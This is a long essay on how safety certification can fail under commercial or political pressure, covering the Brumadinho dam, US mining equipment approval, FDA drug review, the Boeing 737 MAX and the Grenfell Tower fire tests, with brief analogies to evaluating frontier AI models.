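On 25 January 2019 the dam liquefied and gave way within seconds. The mud buried the mine's offices and canteen at lunchtime. A panel of engineers hired by Vale's lawyers concluded in December 2019 that slow deformation inside the dam, together with heavy rain, had set off the collapse. A later study for Brazilian prosecutors pointed to drilling on the dam that day. On either explanation, the dam was so close to its limit that a small disturbance could destroy it.

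### The messages and the companies' defences

In May 2018 one of the TÜV SÜD engineers wrote to colleagues that the dam looked unlikely to reach a safety factor of 1.3 and that, strictly speaking, they could not sign. He added that refusing would stop the mine at once, and that he expected Vale to press them on whether they would sign. Prosecutors say that another consultancy had already calculated a similarly low figure, and that Vale then moved the work to TÜV SÜD.

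The engineers signed after settling on a lower minimum, 1.05, and citing an academic paper to support it. This is the most damaging part of the record, because they appear to have chosen the threshold after they knew roughly what the result would be. A fixed legal minimum would have given them much less freedom to do this.

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It maintains that the declarations complied with Brazilian law and standards, and that the operator was responsible for the dam's safety. The first claim has some substance, since the Brazilian standard set no fixed minimum for this calculation. TÜV SÜD's report also advised Vale to avoid blasting and heavy vehicles near the dam and to keep the water level down. Vale says it relied on outside specialists and had no sign of imminent danger. Each company thus places responsibility on the other, as the Coast Guard and ABS could over *El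 Faro*'s lifeboats.

The declaration's legal force made the pressure worse. If an unfavourable verdict closes a mine, the client has far more reason to pressure the person who gives it. The same would be true of a binding evaluation that could stop the release of a frontier model, so an evaluator with that power needs more protection from the developer than one who only gives advice.

### The court cases

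Vale agreed in February 2021 to pay about 37.7 billion reais (then roughly $7 billion) in a settlement with the state of Minas Gerais and public prosecutors. In 2023 it paid $55.9 million to settle the American securities regulator's accusation that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams.

The criminal case has moved slowly. State prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in 2020, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. After a long dispute over jurisdiction, the case restarted in federal court in January 2023. An appeal court removed Vale's former chief executive from the case in 2024. The trial court scheduled evidence hearings to start in February 2026, seven years after the collapse, and run into 2027.

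In Germany, relatives of the victims and two campaign groups filed a criminal complaint in October 2019 against TÜV SÜD and one of its managers. The town of Brumadinho and the family of an engineer who died also sued the company for damages in Munich, where the court held its first hearing in September 2021. Their case tests whether a European parent company is liable for a certificate its subsidiary signed abroad.

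Without waiting for the courts, Brazil in 2020 banned dams of this type, which builders raise in steps on top of the tailings, and ordered mining companies to dismantle the existing ones.

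## State approval of mining equipment and medicines

PIP could take its implants to any notified body in Europe, but an American company that wants to sell a new medicine, or an electric motor for a gassy coal mine, needs approval from a specific federal agency. After a series of mine explosions, the government built a laboratory where its own staff tested the equipment that manufacturers submitted. Drug companies run their own tests, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the results.

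### The Bureau of Mines and safer explosives

From 1901 to 1910, American coal mines had 111 explosions that each killed five or more people, with 3,316 deaths in all. *A Century of Bureau of Mines/NIOSH Explosives Research* (Mainiero and Verakis) attributes about 44% of the explosions to blasting. Miners loosened coal with black powder, and its flame could ignite methane and coal dust. British and other European researchers had already studied the causes, but many American mining companies were not convinced by their findings.

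On 6 December 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 people by the usual count, though the toll may have been closer to 500. Thirteen days later another explosion killed 239 at the Darr mine in Pennsylvania. In 1908 Congress voted $150,000 for miners' safety and research into explosions. Government staff began testing explosives at Pittsburgh that November and published the first list of "permissible" ones in 1909 (Breslin, 2010, *One Hundred Years of Federal Mining Safety and Health Research*). Permissible explosives produced a shorter, cooler flame. The Bureau of Mines, which Congress created in 1910, took over the testing.

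The government sent manufacturers its requirements before the testing station opened, so they knew what they had to achieve (Bureau of Mines, *The Use of Permissible Explosives*). By 1 March 1913, they had submitted 209 explosives, and 97 were on the permissible list (Hall and Howell, *Tests of Permissible Explosives*, 1913).

The Bureau of Mines could not make anyone use approved equipment. Its *Operation and Maintenance of Electrical Equipment Approved for Permissibility* describes submitting a product as "wholly voluntary", and the states decided what equipment mines could use. A manufacturer whose machine passed could advertise the approval and attach the Bureau's plate to every identical machine. The plate was much like UL's mark, except that the Bureau did not depend on fees for its income. A 1913 law required it to charge enough to cover its expenses, but the money went to the Treasury,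 so the Bureau gained nothing by attracting more applicants or passing more products.

American use of permissible explosives rose from 27 million pounds in 1912 to a peak of 133 million in 1947, and black powder is now illegal in underground coal mines. It is hard to say how much the Bureau's list contributed to these changes, because states and Congress were also passing mine safety laws in those decades.

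### Today's mining laboratory

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Department of Labor, now tests and approves mining equipment at a laboratory in Triadelphia, West Virginia. Its approval has become compulsory before anyone uses electrical equipment in a gassy mine, under the rules described in MSHA's *Testing, Evaluation, and Approval of Electric Motor-Driven Mine Equipment and Accessories* (2024).

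The manufacturer sends in a complete sample with drawings and specifications. Engineers check the design, may take the machine apart to compare it with the drawings, and then test it. A machine can pass either because its circuits are too weak to ignite methane or because its housing is strong enough to contain an explosion. The manufacturer then puts MSHA's plate on each unit and must get the agency's consent before changing the design.

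Since 2003, manufacturers have been able to choose an independent laboratory to test their equipment. MSHA verifies the laboratory's accreditation and independence, reviews its results as part of the evidence, and decides whether to approve the equipment.

MSHA has charged $166 an hour since January 2024, up from $137, according to its *Fee Adjustment for Testing, Evaluation, and Approval of Mining Products* (2023). A product that takes 100 hours therefore costs the applicant $16,600, whether or not MSHA approves it. The applicant must accept an estimate of the maximum fee before testing starts. The fees also cover later audits of approved products. When one commenter objected that MSHA could audit the same company as often as it liked, the agency replied in its 2015 fee rule that it audits a product no more than once a year unless it has a particular reason.

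By law MSHA may keep at most $2.5 million a year in fees. The directorate that runs the laboratory has a budget of $36 million, though it also analyses dust samples and responds to mine emergencies. A manufacturer that took its business away would therefore do the laboratory little harm, but Congress can harm it by holding down its budget. MSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* shows that the directorate's budget stayed the same from 2023 to 2026, while its staff fell from 189 in 2022 to 161 in 2025. The White House has asked for a cut of about 10% in MSHA's total budget for 2027, and the House Appropriations Committee has approved a bill with the same figure (Safety+Health's *House Appropriations Committee approves bill that would cut safety agency budgets*).

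The laboratory is not especially slow. In the 2025 fiscal year it evaluated 253 applications, and MSHA finished 78.6% of its product reviews within 120 days, just short of its 80% target. MSHA's own technical requirements probably caused more delay, because a company might have to redesign equipment already on sale elsewhere before applying to have it approved for American mines. The agency conceded that this may have kept new technology out. Since January 2025 it has also accepted eight national standards, some of them UL's. It rejected six international standards because they lacked certain American safety requirements.

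### The SR-100 breathing device

A self-rescuer is a portable pack that gives a miner up to an hour of breathable air to escape a fire or explosion. In February 1989 MSHA and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, jointly approved the SR-100, made by CSE Corporation of Pennsylvania. Chemicals in the pack produced the oxygen, but they needed time to start reacting, so a small cylinder was supposed to release about nine litres to cover the first few minutes.

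Signs of trouble appeared early. After an explosion at the Sago mine killed 12 miners in January 2006, the only survivor of the trapped crew told investigators that several of their SR-100s had failed. That October, West Virginia's mine safety office tested 16 devices and reported that only one had fully inflated, according to the Associated Press' *MSHA Orders End to Use of Defective Air Packs*. The office suspected that long exposure to extreme temperatures was the cause.

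Since 1982, the federal agencies had been testing self-rescuers taken from working mines. In December 2009, two SR-100s in this programme gave little or no starting oxygen. CSE then found an underfilled cylinder in a newly assembled pack and stopped production and sales. Engineers traced the loss to a leaking threaded joint, but CSE could not link the defect to particular batches, so any of the roughly 70,000 packs in mines might have had it.

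NIOSH and MSHA decided they could tolerate a failure rate of 1%, because every miner had to have a backup within reach. If failures are independent, a miner's two packs would both fail once in 10,000 times. The agencies planned to test 500 packs and allow three failures. They found five failures, as Stein, Ahlers and Berry Ann (2012) report in *Loss of Start-Up Oxygen in CSE SR-100 Self-Contained Self-Rescuers*.

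The limit was three failures in 500 rather than five, which would be exactly 1%, because a sample can make a bad product look better than it is. The agencies said that three or fewer failures would give them 95% confidence that the true rate was no more than 1.25%. On an ordinary binomial calculation, however, packs with that failure rate would pass about 13% of the time, so the confidence was nearer 87%. The sample also left out packs that failed CSE's own inspection for heat, damage or loose chemicals. Of the first 137 packs collected, 28 failed that inspection.

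An approval test on a few new units would probably have missed the fault. With a 1% failure rate, ten packs in a row will work 90% of the time. Testing used devices in bulk, which nobody did routinely for the Omega sprinklers, established the problem, but it took a long time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | Two packs fail in routine field tests |
| October 2010 | Collection of the 500 begins; NIOSH expects to finish testing by 29 December |
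| 29 April 2011 | Fourth failure puts the sample over the limit |
| 26 April 2012 | MSHA orders a phase-out |
| 31 May 2012 | Deadline for users outside mining |
| 26 April 2013 | Deadline for packs that miners wear or carry |
| 31 December 2013 | Deadline for all other packs in mines; approval ends at CSE's request |

Part of the delay came from the government's rules. After Sago, Congress required mines to keep extra self-rescuers, and operators would not hand any over for testing if that left them with fewer than the required number. In five months of random selection, NIOSH got only 109 usable ones. It then turned to two large companies that were already replacing theirs, and tested another 391 in three months.

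The slow phase-out is easier to defend than the slow investigation. About 66,000 SR-100s were still in use, and there were not enough replacements. A miner was better off with a pack that worked 99 times in 100 than with none. The miners' union wanted a faster withdrawal but accepted that it was not feasible. The year between the fourth failure and the order is harder to excuse, since manufacturers could have spent that time making replacements. The agencies had no fee at stake but were still slow to act on a result they already had.

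### How thalidomide strengthened the FDA

The FDA also owes much of its power to disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, a doctor who had joined the FDA the month before, was assigned the application. She thought the safety evidence was poor and declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. Merrell resubmitted it several times, complained to her superiors and contacted the agency about fifty times. Kelsey asked about reports of nerve damage, and later about the effect on unborn children.

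In November 1961, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey was still asking Merrell for evidence that thalidomide was safe when German doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects and its maker withdrew it in West Germany. Thalidomide had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA knows of 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called research. The law let Merrell do this without the FDA's permission.

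In October 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. Previously, they could sell it if the FDA did not object. Companies also had to prove with controlled trials that a drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe. The FDA gained control over trials on people, and patients generally had to give informed consent. The FDA and outside experts later reviewed drugs that had entered the market since 1938 and found about 1,050 of 3,443 products ineffective.

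### How the FDA reviews a drug

A new drug now goes through these steps:

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. The FDA has 30 days to stop the trials. An ethics board must also agree to them.
2. The company runs the trials, usually in three phases. The first gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people to find a safe dose. The second looks for side effects and signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and the third tests the drug on several hundred to about 3,000.
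3. The company applies for approval and hands over its results, including data on individual patients. The FDA has 60 days to reject an incomplete application.
4. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists examine the evidence and often redo the company's analysis. Inspectors may visit the factory and the hospitals that ran the trials. The agency sometimes asks a committee of outside experts to vote, but does not have to follow the vote.
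5. The FDA approves the drug, with a label that sets out its uses and risks, or sends a letter listing what is wrong. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application, or six for a priority drug.
6. After approval, the company must report side effects. The FDA also collects reports from doctors and patients, and searches insurance and hospital records.

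Reviewing a drug company's trials is much cheaper for the government than running them itself, but the company designs the experiments and holds the data. Access to patient records and trial sites gives the FDA a way to catch selective reporting. A regulator that judged frontier models on developers' own tests would need similar access to the raw results.

Even honest trials miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000 and 3,000 people take it in a trial, there is only about a 26% chance that any of them will die from it. Monitoring after approval therefore matters a great deal, but for years it was the weakest part of the system.

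### Vioxx

Merck applied in November 1998 to sell Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis that was meant to be easier on the stomach. The FDA gave it a priority review and approved it on 20 May 1999, a few days before the six-month deadline. In 2000 a Merck trial of about 8,000 patients found at least four times as many heart attacks in patients on Vioxx as in those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, which was possible, but the trial had no placebo group to test this.

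The FDA's advisers discussed the trial in February 2001. The agency could not order a new warning, so it negotiated with Merck, and the label did not change until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes in a placebo-controlled trial. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies risks from trials and patient records to everyone who took the drug.

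Graham told a Senate committee that his managers had pressed him to soften his findings. He also complained that the office that approved drugs made the final decision on what to do when a drug proved dangerous. An office that has approved a drug may be reluctant to admit that it was wrong, even though the FDA did not fear losing Merck as a client. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes and further studies after approval.

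### User fees

By the early 1990s the FDA had too few reviewers, and companies and patients were complaining about how long approvals took. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees, 3.1% were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after, a difference too small to mean much.

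Fees from drug companies now pay for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the FDA's work on human drugs, depending on the year and the activities counted. A full application cost $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year. The company pays when it applies and gets no refund if the FDA rejects the drug.

Companies also pay a yearly fee for each approved drug, and these fees bring in about four-fifths of the total fee revenue. The FDA does not gain income by approving more drugs, because a formula in the law fixes the total and the agency divides it among the products. Each new approval therefore lowers the fee for every product.

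Unlike a certifier paid by its clients, the FDA loses nothing by rejecting a drug, and the company cannot take the drug to another American reviewer. Companies have more influence as a group, because the fee law expires every five years and the FDA negotiates new targets with their trade associations before each renewal. If the law lapsed, the agency would lose much of its staff.

### Approvals close to the deadline

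Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) tested in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* whether the targets led to rushed decisions. They found that approvals bunched up in the weeks just before the deadlines once the fee law was in force. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference:

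| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's strongest | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs have such problems. FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study had the wrong dates or categories for some drugs, and that the link was not statistically significant in the agency's own data. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and said the pattern remained.

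Later work mostly supports the first study. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). This effect is smaller and more believable than the one in the first study.

The deadline may not be the cause. Reviewers can approve easy drugs early, so the drugs approved close to the deadline tend to be the difficult ones. But the 2008 study's comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, presumably among the hardest cases, which counts somewhat against this explanation. If deadlines do cause harm, the harm comes from the FDA's promise of speed in return for the fees, since the FDA doesn't earn more money by approving a drug.

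### Delay, politics and jobs in industry

Faster review also saves lives. Philipson and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew had cost no more than 56,000 years. These estimates depend on assumptions about how much the new drugs helped patients, but the gain would still exceed the loss if the estimates were off by a fair amount. Delays are also harder to avoid when there is only one reviewer, because a company with a good drug cannot apply elsewhere.

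A state agency answers to politicians. In December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's plan to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge later called her decision politically motivated. Patients' groups can also pressure the agency. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease that many families wanted, after ten of its eleven outside advisers had found too little evidence of benefit.

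Some reviewers later work for the companies whose drugs they used to judge. *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers* (Bien and Prasad, 2016) traced 26 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs who had left the agency, and found that 15 went on to work for or advise the drug industry. A reviewer who hopes for such a job may not want a reputation for being difficult. But a company might also pay well for someone who knows how to find the weaknesses in an application.

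## Delegation and privatisation: the Boeing 737 MAX and Grenfell Tower

FDA doctors and MSHA engineers still judge new drugs and mining machines themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the same legal duty for new aircraft, but it let Boeing's own employees do most of the checking on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The British government sold the laboratory that tested whether the walls of tall buildings would burn, but kept writing the fire rules for those buildings. In June 2017 a fire spread up the new cladding of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people.

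### How Boeing employees act for the FAA

The two main approvals for a new airliner are a type certificate, which covers the design, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that a single finished plane matches the design and is safe to fly. Federal law lets the FAA delegate work on both, and it has done so for more than 50 years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the usual reasons, which are that the agency has few staff and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. Regulators in other countries also delegate.

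For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them at manufacturers, and each dealt with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it adopted a new system, fully in place by 2009, in which it authorises the company instead, and the company appoints and manages the people who act for the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 of these "authorised representatives" and paid their salaries. They checked whether tests and analyses met the FAA's rules, and they signed findings on the agency's behalf.

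The FAA was supposed to delegate routine, low-risk tasks and keep anything new or critical to safety, but it could change the split as a project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

The FAA office that supervised Boeing had between 42 and 45 staff, depending on the count, and about two dozen of them were engineers. Each engineer therefore had more than 60 representatives to oversee, as well as their own certification work. In February 2017 three unions representing FAA staff warned against relying so heavily on the company. They wrote that assuming a firm under financial pressure would always make the right findings "contradicts human nature".

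The new system also put Boeing's managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's engineers. This spared the engineers many questions but made it harder for a worried representative to raise a problem informally. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

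### MCAS before the crashes

Boeing designed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus, fitting larger engines to an old airframe in a different position. In some manoeuvres this made the plane less stable, and its nose tended to rise. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The plane had two sensors to measure the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

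Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million a plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of its authorised representatives knew about it. The committee's staff found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing said it had no obligation to share the documents.

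In June 2013 Boeing employees noted that if they presented MCAS as a new function, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and an authorised representative agreed. The FAA at first kept the review of the safety documents covering MCAS for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing.

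The most important change came on 30 March 2016, when Boeing's managers approved a new version of MCAS that could act at low speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of about 0.6. Within hours, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the redesigned system failed.

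It would be too simple to say that the FAA did not know about the redesign, because one of its offices did:

| FAA office | Its part in the certification | What it knew about the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training and the manual | Nothing until after the first crash |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervising Boeing, to which it had delegated MCAS | Nothing until after the first crash |
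| Aircraft Certification Office | Flight tests | Took part in tests of the new version, but did not tell the other two |

Some of Boeing's representatives saw the danger. One asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly worked against a pilot on a test flight, a representative asked about repeated activation and bad sensor data. Colleagues decided the plane broke no real requirement and made minor adjustments. The representative did not raise the matter with the FAA, and no rule required him to. Boeing's chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, later told investigators he had not known that MCAS used one sensor or that it could activate more than once.

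### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots fought it until the plane dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An alert should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017. A representative had agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing had kept delivering planes that did not match their approved design.

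The FAA then made a serious mistake unrelated to delegation. Its own staff estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency only reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 the same sequence brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, with 157 people on board. China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

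### Pressure on the people who signed

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

FAA employees felt pressure too. In a survey of the agency's safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. But FAA managers did overrule their own specialists on lightning protection for the Boeing 787 and on rudder cable protection for the MAX, both times in Boeing's favour. Doing the technical work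 in-house would not have helped if managers then ignored it.

### Boeing's reply and the case against delegation

Boeing disputed part of this history. In a letter of 3 September 2020, its lawyer wrote that the 2013 meeting had ended with an agreement to keep using the name MCAS, which does not suggest a plan to hide it. The committee's staff answered that, according to the same record, the name was for internal use only and Boeing would describe the system to outsiders as part of speed trim. The record supports the committee on this point. In January 2021 Boeing also admitted, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Only one of the pilots stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

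Boeing and the FAA also maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that both had followed the established process. However, the FAA's guidance did not deal properly with new technology in old models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

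Democratic staff wrote the House report, often in angry language, but the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, was about as critical. Its staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

An international panel that reviewed the certification at the FAA's request thought that the agency's own engineers would probably have spotted the danger in MCAS if they had known the details. This is convincing about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, which worried even some of Boeing's representatives, but less so about the pilots' reactions, since the assumption that they would respond within four seconds came from the FAA's own guidance. An FAA engineer who did not know about the ten-second test might have accepted the same assumption. The agency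 therefore needed Boeing's information at least as much as it needed to assess MCAS itself.

### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but tried to correct the faults that had affected MCAS:

- A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the pilots, including how it might fail.
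- The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave.
- The FAA must approve each new representative individually, and representatives may speak to the agency directly.
- Managers who interfere with representatives face fines, and manufacturers' employees have stronger protection as whistleblowers.

The first two rules closely fit the MCAS case. The others depend on whether employees feel safe using them. An expert panel set up by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its representatives to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and job rankings. An AI developer's safety staff would be in much the same position if a government let them sign findings on the government's behalf.

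The law also set a December 2022 deadline for new airliners to have a modern system for warning crews about faults. The FAA had excused the MAX from this requirement, partly because of the cost. Two later versions of the MAX missed the deadline, so Congress let them go without the system if Boeing improved the angle sensing and gave pilots a way to silence false alarms. Airlines would also have to add these improvements to older MAX planes. The FAA approved the last of these versions in October 2026, which triggered the requirements for the whole fleet, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

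### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the four bolts holding the panel to allow a repair and had not put them back. There was no record of the removal. The Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its workers, and said that weak oversight by the FAA had contributed.

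The case suggests that government inspectors are not the whole answer. The FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes in 2019, so the agency itself had cleared this one a few weeks before the airline began to fly it. When the FAA cleared the plane, the cabin wall already covered the panel. A final inspection cannot easily catch a fault that later work has hidden, which is why nineteenth-century surveyors visited wooden ships before the planking went on.

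The FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month and sent more inspectors into the factories. A later audit by the inspector general found weaknesses in how the agency identified and resolved production problems on the 737 and 787, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for faults from around the time of the accident. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX after the representative had found that it did not meet the standards. The reform law had been in force for about three years at the time of the alleged pressure.

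### What the FAA took back and returned

News reports often say that the FAA ended and then restored Boeing's right to "certify its own planes". This refers only to airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. Boeing's representatives never lost their general authority to make findings about designs, though the 2020 law restricts it, and the FAA renewed that authority for three years in 2025. The dates for the certificates come from Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*:

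| Period | New 737 MAX planes | New 787s |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | Boeing | Boeing |
| 2019 to 2022 | FAA | Boeing |
| 2022 to September 2025 | FAA | FAA |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | Boeing and FAA in alternate weeks | Boeing and FAA in alternate weeks |
| Since late July 2026 | Boeing | Boeing |

The alternate weeks were a sensible way for the FAA to test Boeing before trusting it again. The FAA compared the two sets of inspections and said the findings were similar. But Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison, so the result is stronger evidence that they can meet the government's standard than that they will when their work isn't being compared. The FAA could test this by repeating a sample of Boeing's inspections without notice.

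The agency says its own inspectors can now look for defects earlier in production. This may be a better use of their time, since the missing bolts were left out during production. The agency has also let production rise to 47 planes a month, so its inspectors have more planes to check.

### The sale of the Building Research Establishment

The Building Research Establishment (BRE) began as a government research station in 1921. It tested materials, investigated fires and advised the officials who wrote the building regulations. In 1997 the government sold it to a body without shareholders, now a charity called the BRE Trust, so nobody would receive dividends from lenient tests. But BRE now had to earn its own income, and much of it came from the manufacturers whose products it tested, with the government also a customer.

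BRE's best-known fire test used a full-size section of wall, several metres high, with a fire burning at its base. The wall passed if the temperature further up stayed below a set limit. The result applied only to that exact combination of cladding, insulation, barriers and fixings, so strictly speaking it did not cover a wall with different cladding.

Builders could also follow the government's guidance, which accepted cladding that met a standard called "Class 0". Laboratories tested for this by exposing the surface of a small sample to heat. The panels on Grenfell Tower had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The metal could protect the plastic in a small test, but not in a large fire.

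In the summer of 2001, sixteen years before the Grenfell fire, BRE tested a wall with the same type of panel as the tower's, under contract to the government. Flames reached 20 metres within about five minutes. Officials had the results by September 2002, according to Inside Housing's *Catastrophic fire test in 2002 meant government should have had no doubt*, but they issued no warning and left Class 0 in the guidance. BRE was already private, and in this case it gave the state the information it needed.

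### The insulation tests

BRE's conduct was much worse when manufacturers were paying. Celotex, an insulation company, wanted to sell a plastic foam called RS5000 for tall buildings. A wall containing the foam failed BRE's fire test in February 2014. In May, BRE tested a second wall, which also contained fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards close to the instruments that determined the result, and it passed. BRE's report did not mention the boards, and Celotex used it to sell RS5000, which became the main insulation on Grenfell Tower.

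The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) found that Celotex had acted dishonestly and that BRE had been complicit in the test. Celotex says the wall passed when the company later had it tested without the extra boards. Even if that is true, BRE had certified a result for a wall that differed from the one described in its test report, and readers of that test report could not have known.

Kingspan, a larger insulation company, misused a genuine test result. A wall with its K15 foam passed a fire test at BRE in 2005. Kingspan then changed the foam, and a wall with the new version failed badly in 2007. The company kept relying on the 2005 result for years and told customers that K15 was suitable for tall buildings in general. The inquiry found that this claim was false and that Kingspan knew it.

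The inquiry found that weak record-keeping and supervision at BRE made its tests easier to manipulate, and that senior staff had advised manufacturers on how to pass. It said BRE had "sacrificed rigorous application of principle to its commercial interests" (quoted in Inside Housing's *Failed by incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed*).

### Certificates that nobody checked

Few architects read fire-test reports. They relied on certificates that summarised what a product could do, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* calls these certificates a powerful marketing tool. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which manufacturers paid, certified the Grenfell cladding panels and K15. Local Authority Building Control, which represents the councils' building inspectors, certified K15 and RS5000.

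The manufacturer, Arconic, had test results showing that its panels burned far more readily when bent into box-shaped "cassettes", the form used on Grenfell Tower, than when riveted flat. It did not give these results to the BBA, whose certificate covered both forms. The BBA could have insisted on seeing the missing data or refused the certificate, but the inquiry found that it had "an ingrained willingness to accommodate customers".

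Local Authority Building Control had a public role, but it did no better. It repeated manufacturers' claims without checking their technical accuracy. Council inspectors could then rely on a certificate from their own representative body, which had relied on the manufacturer. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which is supposed to check certifiers and test houses, depended too much on what they chose to tell it.

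### What privatisation changed

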